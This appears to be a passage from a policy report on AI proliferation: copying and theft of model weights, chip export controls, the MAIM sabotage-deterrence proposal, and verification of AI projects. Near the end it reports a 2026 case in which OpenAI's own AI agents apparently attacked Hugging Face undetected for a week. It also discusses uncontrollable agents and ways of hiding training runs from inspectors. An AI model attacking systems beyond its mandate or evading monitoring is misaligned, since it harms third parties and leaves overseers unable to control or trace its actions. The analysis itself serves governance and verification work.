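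Copying the finished model costs almost nothing. Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has about 1.05 trillion parameters, or weights. At one byte per parameter, the file takes up about 1 terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A link that carries 10 billion bits a second can transfer its 8.4 trillion bits in 14 minutes. The amount the developer spent on training does not affect the transfer time for a file of a given size.

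An inspector's audit can reveal that plutonium was stolen, because the owner has less of it, but no later audit will reveal that a model was copied, because the original file is unchanged. The developer can instead watch for large transfers and slow them down. At 100 million bits a second, the same file would take about 23 hours to leave the building, which gives security staff a chance to notice.

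Running the model, unlike copying it, requires enough chips to hold the weights in memory. An Nvidia H200, a powerful chip that is now two generations old, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding Large 4 takes eight of them. Sending the file to 1,000 people is cheap, but they would need about 8,000 of these chips to each run a separate copy. However, one running copy can serve many users at once, and smaller models need far fewer chips.

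How much the chips matter therefore depends on what someone wants to do. A terrorist looking for help with a pathogen may need only one copy of a model. A government that wants AI to do the work of a million engineers needs a great many chips, however it got the model. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's economic power to depend on both how many chips it has and how good its AI is.

### How a capability spreads

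The simplest way for AI models to spread is open release. Klyman and Piliero noted in 2024 that many models one generation behind the best were free to download. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the leading open-weight models were about four months behind the most capable models overall. If that is right, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closely guarded model might be available to everyone about four months later.

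The estimate describes general capability, and a model can do well on tests without being as useful in practice, so the lag for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. It also depends on companies continuing to publish their best work, and they could stop or governments could make them stop. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. They compare such a release to publishing a recipe for a biological weapon, which people could go on using indefinitely.

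Theft is the second route, and it may not require much technical skill. An employee might take the weights in the belief that everyone should have them. A researcher who visits family in another country might come under pressure from officials there. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend better vetting and giving only staff who need the weights access to them, but they do not think companies can keep out a superpower's intelligence services. A company that tried might have to move its staff to an isolated site and dismiss many of its foreign researchers. At most American AI companies, more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals. Hendrycks and colleagues settle for security good enough to stop terrorists and ideologically motivated employees.

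Soviet spies learned a great deal about the American bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and make its own plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights gets the finished product and needs only the chips to run it.

A company can also copy much of a model's ability without access to its file. In a method called distillation, it asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of the Chinese company DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models. The copy usually picks up only what the answers reveal, and training it still takes chips. Developers can close suspicious accounts and check customers' identities, but any answers they sell to the public can still be used as training material.

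Finally, reproducing an AI ability from scratch takes less compute over time. A team including researchers from Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the compute needed would fall about 64-fold in four years, which would lower the cost of training even if chips got no cheaper.

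| Compute needed halves every | Cost, four years later, of matching a $100 million model |
|---|---|
| 5 months | $0.13 million |
| 8 months | $1.6 million |
| 14 months | $9.3 million |

Estimates of how fast the price of using a model has fallen vary even more. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index found that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (short pieces of text) between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. Epoch AI reported in March 2025 that prices were falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The rate depends mainly on which task and standard of performance the researchers choose. Epoch's fastest declines were also the most recent, so there was less evidence that they would last.

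All these figures are prices for matching the performance of older models. The best models have become more expensive to train, because developers spend the savings on making them better. Most people are therefore priced out of only the newest abilities, and only for a while. Uranium enrichment also became cheaper, but the change from the half-mile building at Oak Ridge to a centrifuge plant the size of a cafeteria took about twenty years.

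### How far chips resemble uranium

Chip production is more concentrated than uranium enrichment has been for decades. According to AI Frontiers, Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the manufacture of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Many countries could build a simple centrifuge on their own, if Kemp is right, but even Taiwan needs foreign machines to make its best chips.

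Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. They aim to keep the chips from terrorists and small hostile states, not from every rival. They point out that the compute used to train a model has a correlation of over 95 per cent with its results on standard tests, which supports using compute as a guide to what a model can do. But the correlation does not mean that the compute needed for a given result will stay the same, and the halving estimates suggest that it falls quickly.

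Under the proposal, anyone selling advanced chips would apply for a licence that named the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Sellers with a good record might be exempt if they reported every resale. Officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, helped by tamper-evident cameras. They would also confirm the disposal of old chips, so that nobody could report a chip as scrap and then sell it.

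Unlike uranium, a chip can also help to enforce the rules. Suppose a trusted computer in Singapore sends a coded question to a chip and gets the right answer back in 4 milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 4-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 400 kilometres away and cannot be in Beijing. A smuggler can delay the answer but cannot make it travel faster than light. Hendrycks and colleagues say this method could locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. A chip could shut itself down if it failed the test or did not receive regular permission to continue.

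They do not claim that such features would stop all smuggling, since a skilled owner might tamper with the chip. But chips go out of date within a few years, and each new generation could have better protection. This short lifespan gives chip suppliers another advantage that uranium suppliers lack. A country cut off from new chips falls further behind every year unless it can make its own, whereas plutonium from the 1960s still works in a bomb.

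### Smuggled chips and rented chips

AI Frontiers cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China despite existing controls. *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the Singapore company Megaspeed is suspected of diverting advanced chips to China, though this remains unproven.

Chinese companies also found a way to use advanced AI chips without importing them. As American controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that companies based in China could not lawfully buy the best chips but could apparently rent time on them in neighbouring countries. Tracking the chips' locations would not have prevented this, because the chips were where their owners said they were.

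In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, issued a rule that it said would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to a large amount of computing power. The rule also covers access for companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia, Iran and North Korea. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how much calculation the chips can do. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate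 that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

The limit resembles the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium, but it has less basis in physics, because a bomb needs a critical mass and AI has no comparable threshold at 750 chips. At eight H200s per copy, a Chinese company could stay under the limit and still run more than 90 copies of a model the size of Large 4, though it could not train a leading model with so few chips. The rule therefore restricts large-scale training and use but hardly affects someone who needs only a few copies.

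The rule also applies to chips already in place. If a data centre in Malaysia later begins to rent too much computing power to Chinese companies, its owner must get a licence, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Suppliers must find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social networks use to recommend products and posts.

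The United States also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries where nearly every buyer of these chips needs a licence, bringing the total to about 45. American-owned buyers in these five countries are exempt only if the exporter reports each month what it shipped, how much and to whom. These reports are a small step towards the records that Hendrycks and colleagues want.

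These restrictions stop short of a ban. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that officials will judge applications for data centres case by case and have not said what they will consider. The rule may also face a legal challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that a company renting out computing power was not exporting anything, and had supported a bill that would have given it clear authority over remote access.

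The same rule removed an American control on exporting certain model weights. The practical change is small, because that control came from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration had already said it would not enforce. But American policy now relies even more heavily on controlling chips.

### Why China turned down American chips

Nuclear suppliers could assume that a country trying to build a bomb wanted the goods they were withholding. China's response to Nvidia's H200 shows that chip suppliers cannot always make the same assumption. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the chip to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the terms, which included testing in the United States, a 25 per cent tariff and a limit of half the quantity sold to American customers. Washington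 approved ten Chinese buyers.

Beijing then restricted the imports, because it wanted Chinese companies to use Chinese chips. By November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland. Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended in October, but said on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

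The Chinese government evidently thinks depending on American chips is worse than a shortage, but this does not show that Chinese chips are as good as American ones. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that Chinese companies face growing demand for computing power, so leaving 600,000 chips in a warehouse probably holds them back. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese companies could eventually reproduce the technology, partly because the controls make it more profitable to try. Nobody knows yet whether that will take five years or twenty.

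The politics also differ from the nuclear case. The superpowers both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading, but American chip controls mainly target China, the other leading AI power, which has a strong incentive to defeat them. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures after the November rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

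Hendrycks and colleagues hope China would also want to keep advanced chips from terrorists, just as the United States wanted Russia to guard its uranium after the Soviet Union collapsed. That seems reasonable, but agreement would be easier if chip controls were not also a tool in the competition between the two countries.

### Whether controls can shut anyone out

A commentary in AI Frontiers argues that no version of nuclear export controls will work for AI. It describes the non-proliferation regime as essentially an export cartel, a group of suppliers who agree on what to sell and to whom. A cartel works only if its members control something "excludable", meaning that others cannot get it without them. In the commentary's view, enriched uranium and plutonium meet this condition but chips do not, because smugglers move them, competitors will learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce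 the number needed.

The nuclear controls did not fully meet this standard either once centrifuges spread, but the delay they caused was still useful. AI Frontiers accepts that export controls can gain time, so the disagreement is about how much time and how to use it.

If chip controls leave a country with a tenth of the leader's compute, and the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, the country can match the leader's present model in roughly 27 months. The faster and slower estimates give about 17 and 47 months. This assumes that the country learns of the better algorithms, and by then the leader will have better models. The country could also download an open-weight model much sooner. Chip controls may therefore delay a rival's own development by a few years but delay its access to a similar model by only a few months.

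AI Frontiers also argues that even one old, crude nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner, while AI becomes more valuable by degrees, as an aircraft engine does. A country with last year's model can already use it for intelligence analysis, logistics and most business tasks, so denying it this year's model achieves less than denying it a first nuclear weapon. The commentary allows that superintelligence could be an exception but considers the idea unproven.

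This is a good reason not to expect too much from export controls, but it also makes leaks less serious. One missing bomb in a hundred could cause a catastrophe, while a buyer who gets one missing chip in a hundred gains only about 1 per cent of the computing power. Because computing power grows with the number of chips, export controls can still be worth having even if some chips get through.

Some dangers, however, do not require many chips. Once a model can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, one copy may be enough to cause harm, and eight smuggled chips could run it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also want secure weights and built-in safeguards, although users can often remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Chip controls work best against threats that require many chips, such as training a new leading model or running millions of AI workers.

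AI Frontiers favors building on bodies that set standards for particular uses, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. That would probably help honest companies and governments use AI safely, but it would do little to stop someone who has downloaded a dangerous model and does not care about standards.

### Whether AI could help more states get the bomb

AI may also make it easier for countries to build nuclear weapons in secret. A language model could supply some of the practical knowledge that weapons programmes used to get from experienced engineers, and 3D printers might make centrifuge parts that export controls would otherwise block. A country would still need fissile material. Allison and Herzog point out that a country can turn this material into a weapon in a small laboratory, so foreign observers have long concentrated on its production. If AI helped to hide production,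 observers would lose their best warning.

The size of the danger is uncertain. AI Frontiers compares AI to training more physicists, which also makes weapons easier to build. Allison and Herzog cite the scholar Montgomery, who thinks states may struggle to adopt new technologies in their nuclear programmes, as they have before. They reply that AI is different because it is widely available and many people already know how to use it.

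The simulated race between hiding and detection gives each side a score for its technology. In 2025, countries trying to hide a weapons programme have 20 points and those trying to detect one have 50. The hiders' score rises towards a ceiling of 120, while the detectors gain 5 points in the third year and 4 in the seventh. As the hiders pull ahead, the chance of detecting a programme falls, but never below 10 per cent.

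The model also assumes that secret attempts to build a bomb begin at a rate of 5 per cent a year, representing ten technically advanced countries that each have a 0.5 per cent chance of trying each year. Multiplying this rate by the chance of escaping detection and adding up over ten years gives R, the expected number of undetected attempts. The probability of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−R).

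Allison and Herzog run the model with three speeds of progress in hiding technology. They also test what happens if governments make three large improvements in detection within six years, and if a big lead for the hiders tempts more countries to try.

| Early doubling time of hiding technology | Detection improves slowly | Detection improves quickly | Detection improves slowly and a lead tempts more countries |
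|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16 per cent | Under 1 per cent | 16 per cent |
| 25 months | 23 per cent | 12 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 7 months | 33 per cent | 32 per cent | 76 per cent |

Allison and Herzog call the model a heuristic (an aid to thinking), not a prediction. The percentages depend almost entirely on when the hiders overtake the detectors. Once the hiders have a clear lead, a programme has a 90 per cent chance of escaping notice, so each further year adds about 0.045 to R (0.05 × 0.9). The hiders overtake after about six years in the slowest scenario and about one year in the fastest.

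The worst figure, 76 per cent, also depends on the assumption that the rate at which attempts begin can rise as much as fourfold. If that rate stayed at 5 per cent a year, the ten-year probability could not exceed about 36 per cent, even if the hiders were far ahead from the first day. Allison and Herzog chose the fourfold limit because it seemed plausible, not because of any precedent.

The model is more useful for comparing policies. Its results suggest that better detection helps most early, before the hiders catch up. If their technology improves very fast, better detection makes hardly any difference unless a lead also tempts more countries to try, and even then it only lowers the figure from 76 to 59 per cent. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments would then gain more by controlling exports and AI model weights, or by giving countries fewer reasons to want the bomb. Controls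 on weights have to come before an AI model's release, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. A security guarantee can still persuade a country not to build a bomb after it has learned how.

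## Hidden AI projects, sabotage threats and verification, 2025 and 2026

A foreign government can photograph the building where a company trains its AI models, but it cannot tell from the outside what the models can do. Rivals can limit each other's weapons only if each has some idea of what the other has. In March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that states deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any attempt. Critics doubt that a state could recognize such an attempt in time. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to treat chips like enriched uranium. Other researchers are looking for verification methods that a suspicious government might accept.

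### What outsiders can see

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, compares inspecting AI data centres with inspecting missile silos and fermenters. Missile silos are large, fixed and plainly military. A fermenter looks much the same whether it is producing beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large data centre is nearly as easy to find as a silo, but its purpose is almost as hard to judge as a fermenter's.

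| What an observer can see | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| A large data centre | Whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions |
| Power use and heat | How much the developer's algorithms get out of each chip |
| Chip purchases | Whether the buyer is planning a leading model or an ordinary cloud service |
| Hiring and published research | What the researchers have found and kept to themselves |

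A single cluster of chips may serve researchers, paying customers, intelligence agencies and the military in the same week. A developer can also make an existing model more capable by letting it compute for longer before it answers, so there may be no new training run to detect.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments that watch only chips, computing power and data centres could miss the most important advances, because new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter just as much. His main example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after spending much less than American companies spent on their leading models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. DeepSeek was not hiding R1 and published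 its weights, so a secret project could presumably surprise them more.

Arnold thinks that, for now, China can learn about American AI projects more easily than the United States can learn about Chinese ones. American AI companies have poor security and work in an open society, while Chinese companies have close ties to a government that keeps its citizens under heavy surveillance. But many Chinese companies publish their models, which lets American analysts test them.

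### No AI equivalent of a nuclear test

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground and usually releases radioactive material, so other countries can detect it and learn that a state can build a working bomb. But a state can build weapons without announcing a test, as Israel and South Africa did. In the early 1960s, seismologists also could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, while Khrushchev offered three. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the test-ban treaty of 1963 left out underground tests.

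A nuclear test happens at a specific time, and physics makes it hard to conceal. The Modern War Institute lists "threshold observability" as a limit of the nuclear analogy, because people often assume that great powers will know how far and how fast their rivals' AI has advanced. A successful training run produces only a file. The developer then has to test the model to find out what it can do, and can keep the results secret.

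Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release in 2026 so that hackers could not exploit it, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Outsiders knew about Mythos because the company told them, but a military laboratory with a similar model would have strong reasons to keep it secret. AI abilities also tend to improve gradually, so even the laboratory might not know exactly when its model became dangerous.

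### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), echoing mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. They argue that a country with the only superintelligence could invent new weapons much faster than anyone else, perhaps including some that defeat a nuclear deterrent. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use this power peacefully, so they would prefer to disable the project before it succeeded. A government that expected such sabotage might not start one.

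The threatened sabotage could escalate from secret tampering with a rival's training run to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds attacks on the chip supply and suggests that such a situation may arise even if nobody plans it.

To make the situation safer, the proposal asks states to tell each other what would provoke sabotage, build data centres far from cities, develop ways to inspect each other's projects, and avoid fortifying the data centres too heavily. The last request has a precedent in 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other.

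The resemblance to nuclear deterrence is otherwise fairly loose. A nuclear power threatens to punish an attack after it happens, while a state following MAIM threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They use the nuclear parallel mainly as a teaching aid, and hope MAIM would hold for some years, until states could agree on something easier to verify.

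For MAIM to work, a state must be able to detect a dangerous project, and both sides must recognize the red line that the project has crossed. Sabotage must then stop the project without causing a war.

The RAND researcher Iskander Rehman and his colleagues question whether the threat would deter anyone even then. A state that ignores it loses its AI project to sabotage, which leaves it about as badly off as if it had obeyed and given the project up. Suppose a project costs $100 billion and superintelligence would be worth $1 trillion to the first country to build it. If failure brings no other punishment, the project is worth attempting unless sabotage succeeds more than 90% of the time.

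Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage would be useful even against a government determined to continue. Such a government would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it refused all talks, its rivals would learn something about its intentions. These are good reasons to expect delay, but they support a weaker claim than deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any government would continue against such resistance, which is harder to judge because no government has faced it.

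### Recognizing the red line

The clearest red line in the proposal is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves and each generation designs the next. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that the proposal's red lines are unclear and that nobody could monitor them. A company might let AI do a quarter of its research, then half, then nearly all of it, and the data centre would look the same throughout.

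Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line does not have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has brought down the American power grid. This is weak evidence that a vague red line deters, since rivals may have had other reasons for leaving the grid alone. A national blackout would also be obvious to everyone, whereas two governments could honestly disagree about whether a recursion had begun.

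Hendrycks and Khoja also disagree with another critic, David Abecassis, about how quickly a recursion could reach superintelligence. Abecassis thinks it could happen within days or weeks, too quickly for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. Even a few months might be short for a government that has to notice the project, confirm what it is and decide to attack another great power.

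Arnold worries that an intelligence service might overlook a new algorithm, or might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that China was about to win the race. A simple calculation, not his own, suggests that needless attacks could be common. Suppose a rival has 50 large data centres, one of which contains a dangerous project. Analysts correctly flag a dangerous site 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flag a harmless one 10 per cent of the time. They would flag about five harmless sites, so a flagged site would have only about a 16 per cent chance of being the dangerous one.

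Leaders might attack it anyway. If they believe that losing the race would be ten times as bad for them as attacking, an attack makes sense to them at any probability above 10 per cent. They would then be wrong about five times in six. Each side would know the other was making the same calculation, and might strike early for fear of being struck, as in Schelling's account of surprise attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this but say that poor information would make a race for superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM, and that MAIM's inspections and agreed warnings would help. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks the alternative is an unrestrained race, but less persuasive if they think states could develop the inspections without the threats.

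### Whether sabotage would work, and where it would stop

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are currently easy to sabotage. Data centres are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily. Most companies have lax security, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would be slow and expensive, and would hold a developer back in the AI race.

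Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect security to improve, especially at projects with government support. Such projects could use many AI systems to find and fix weaknesses in their security. Very few cyberattacks have done severe, well-aimed damage, even in wars between countries skilled at carrying them out. If hacking and covert sabotage stopped working, missiles would be the only threat left, and a state might fire them at a nuclear power after mistaking an ordinary data centre for a secret AI project.

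Sabotage would also have a less lasting effect on an AI data centre than on a uranium plant. If a missile destroys a data centre, the developer loses the chips, but it may have copies of the model elsewhere, and its researchers still know the algorithms. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that algorithms and chips would keep improving until a dangerous project no longer needed a large data centre. They conclude that MAIM could slow progress for a while but not stop it permanently.

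Fortifying the data centres is also dangerous because, according to Hendrycks and Khoja, a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose to start a war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that states could deliberately increase their ability to watch and sabotage each other to keep the situation stable. But a spy with enough access to judge a rival's progress can probably also steal its methods, as Arnold notes, and a state that can stop a dangerous project can also use that ability against a harmless competitor.

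Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject MAIM. They think it could give researchers more time to make AI safer, but that states in confrontation might train AI systems to seek power over their enemies. They cannot tell whether MAIM or an open race would be more likely to lead to nuclear war.

### Knowing who attacked

A threat to retaliate works best if an attacker expects its victim to know whom to blame. Satellites can usually show which country an intercontinental missile came from. Sabotage of an AI project can be harder to trace, because a hacker can work through computers in several other countries and a ruined training run may look like an ordinary fault. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI deterrence is not like nuclear deterrence, partly because the attacker is difficult to identify.

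Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because a government may abandon a project that somebody is likely to sabotage, no matter who. This is probably right about the decision to start a project. But they also say that a government can use early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, and the rival has to know who did it for the warning to work. If American engineers cannot tell whether China, Russia or a faulty chip spoiled their work, the United States will not know whose demands to consider, and it might retaliate against the wrong country.

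The 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, gives some idea of how long attribution can take. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. According to a technical report OpenAI published in August, OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own AI agents had likely carried it out. OpenAI could search its own records. A foreign government would have had less evidence, and a state that had ordered such an attack would be unlikely to publish a report about it. One case cannot show how long attribution usually takes, but a week is longer than the six days Kennedy had to think about the missiles in Cuba before he told the country about them.

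### Counting chips and trusting them

Because so much is invisible from outside, better checks would need the inspected country's cooperation. Daley examines a possible agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a certain amount of computation. Each country's laws would require AI companies and data-centre operators to keep records they could not secretly alter. A joint body would compare these records with a list of chips and ask to visit if the two did not match.

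Accounting for chips' computing time resembles the IAEA's accounting for plutonium, and in both cases a small percentage missing from the records can be a large amount. Suppose a country has a million listed chips, which provide 365 million chip-days of computing a year. If inspectors can account for 97 per cent of it, about 11 million chip-days are still unexplained, enough to run 100,000 chips for more than three months. That could hide the training of a leading model. The chips would have to work together, however, so a gap of scattered idle hours would matter less than one large cluster with missing records.

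Hardware attached to the chips could keep some of the records. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small extra processor that would be sealed in an enclosure with each AI chip. It could prove to outsiders how the owner had used the chip, and could also block uses that an agreement forbade.

China would have good reason to suspect a processor designed in the United States. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that rival countries design the processor together and justify every choice to each other. Alternatively, each side could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results. They think this might raise the extra cost from about 5 per cent of the chip's price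 to 10 per cent, which they consider acceptable.

Inspectors would also have to watch the factories and take some of the finished devices apart. If they tested one device in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one compromised device if there were 1,000 of them, about 10 per cent if there were 100, and more than 99 per cent if there were 5,000. Large-scale cheating would therefore be risky, but someone who only wanted to get a powerful model out of the system might need just one compromised device.

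Older chips without the extra processor would need a separate register, and intelligence agencies would have to look for secret stockpiles. Aarne and Petrie accept that some people would still get small numbers of unregistered chips, but they think the system could control the most powerful models, which need far more chips.

Even complete records of computing would not show what a model can do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts this with the INF Treaty, whose inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a similar permitted one by measuring the neutrons from its warheads. AI researchers have no comparable way to measure harm. They have begun to study what happens inside a model as it answers, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

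Auditors could test the models directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could learn things that satellite images cannot show. But the Chinese government would have little reason to trust their findings, and American companies would be unlikely to welcome Chinese evaluators instead.

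### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley argues that inspectors cannot easily learn whether a country is keeping an agreement without also learning other things. Records of chip use might reveal how often a company runs experiments, which data centres do military work and how quickly the country could expand its computing in an emergency. AI makes this worse because a rival could store records that look harmless today and analyse them later with better models.

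A country that fears spying will release less information, so its rival will be less sure that the country is complying. Politicians who dislike the agreement will cite this uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better analysis can therefore make an agreement harder to reach, even as it helps detect cheating.

Daley thinks the dispute over three or seven inspections came from the same problem. Seismologists could not have worked out the right number, because it depended on how much doubt each government would tolerate. An AI agreement would raise many similar questions, such as how large a secret training run inspectors would need to be able to detect, and how soon.

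He proposes that monitoring systems reveal only whether a country is complying, and that the inspected country be able to check what information has left its territory. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile government. He also wants joint teams to test possible ways of cheating before negotiations begin, so that opponents find it harder to invent new doubts at the last minute.

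### When a leader would refuse

Daley's agreement would only require each country to warn the other before a large training run, without limiting AI development. He thinks both might accept this if they expected any lead to be small and temporary, because being surprised could force either one into an expensive emergency effort. A country that expected its lead to become permanent would refuse, since a warning would help its rival catch up in time. It might also refuse if it could easily hide its projects, or if inspectors were likely to learn things more valuable than the warnings it received.

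The country that is behind may refuse too, as the Soviet Union did with the Baruch Plan. A warning agreement makes refusal less likely, because that country can keep working. But it also provides less safety, since both countries could continue until one built something dangerous.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show how much the case for racing depends on what winning is worth. Two countries each decide whether to race. If neither does, each scores 3. On the usual view, a country that races alone scores 4 and the other scores 0, while if both race they score 2 each, so each country does better by racing whatever the other does.

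Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this overstates the gains from racing and understates the danger. They lower the score for racing alone to 3 and the score when both race to 1. A country that is certain its rival will not race then gains nothing by racing. But if the rival races, racing scores 1 and holding back scores 0, so with these numbers even a slight suspicion that the rival will race makes racing the better choice. Although they warn against taking the exact numbers seriously, the example shows why they consider verification and penalties for cheating essential.

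Inspectors who discover a secret training run after the developer has copied the model are too late to prevent the advance. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, quick inspections and penalties that the parties have agreed in advance, such as closer inspection or the loss of market access.

### Twenty-two years

Twenty-two years passed between the Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but serious talks on the treaty began only in 1965 and took about three years. The two superpowers spent much longer coming to want the same thing. Technical preparation can also be slow. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing the methods that later went into the treaty banning all nuclear tests.

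Even if talks took only three years, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about 23-fold at the eight-month halving rate. A compute limit that negotiators chose at the start would then miss projects that used less than a twentieth of that compute to produce models as capable as those the limit was meant to catch. Aarne and Petrie say states would have to keep reviewing and renegotiating such limits. Daley suggests short rounds of joint testing, which unofficial groups could start before governments agree on anything.

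Slowing AI down would give negotiators more time. Besides outside evaluators, Amodei called for companies to coordinate the pace of progress and for global cooperation. The last two probably depend on each other, because companies in one country have reason to hesitate to slow down if they think foreign competitors will carry on.

Governments can agree on some measures much faster than on limits. The superpowers agreed on their hotline only eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, because it did not require either side to give up weapons or admit inspectors.

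### The US–China dialogue

Talks between the United States and China have so far produced arrangements closer to the hotline than to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said at the time that one aim was to keep advanced models away from non-state actors.

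When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They planned the next round of talks for November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Washington calls the arrangement the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI. Beijing said it respected the American wording but did not confirm Trump's claim that Xi liked it. Bessent said future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

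The White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not define which incidents the two sides would report or what they would share, according to *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the American broadcaster VOA, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thinks news of any incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

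Such a channel could help with attribution, because a government could use it to admit that an attack came from an AI system in its own country and had been an accident. But a government can report only what it knows. In July, OpenAI did not know for a week that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so it could not have told Washington any sooner. Triolo says both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. The other side would also have to believe the admission, as with the hotline.

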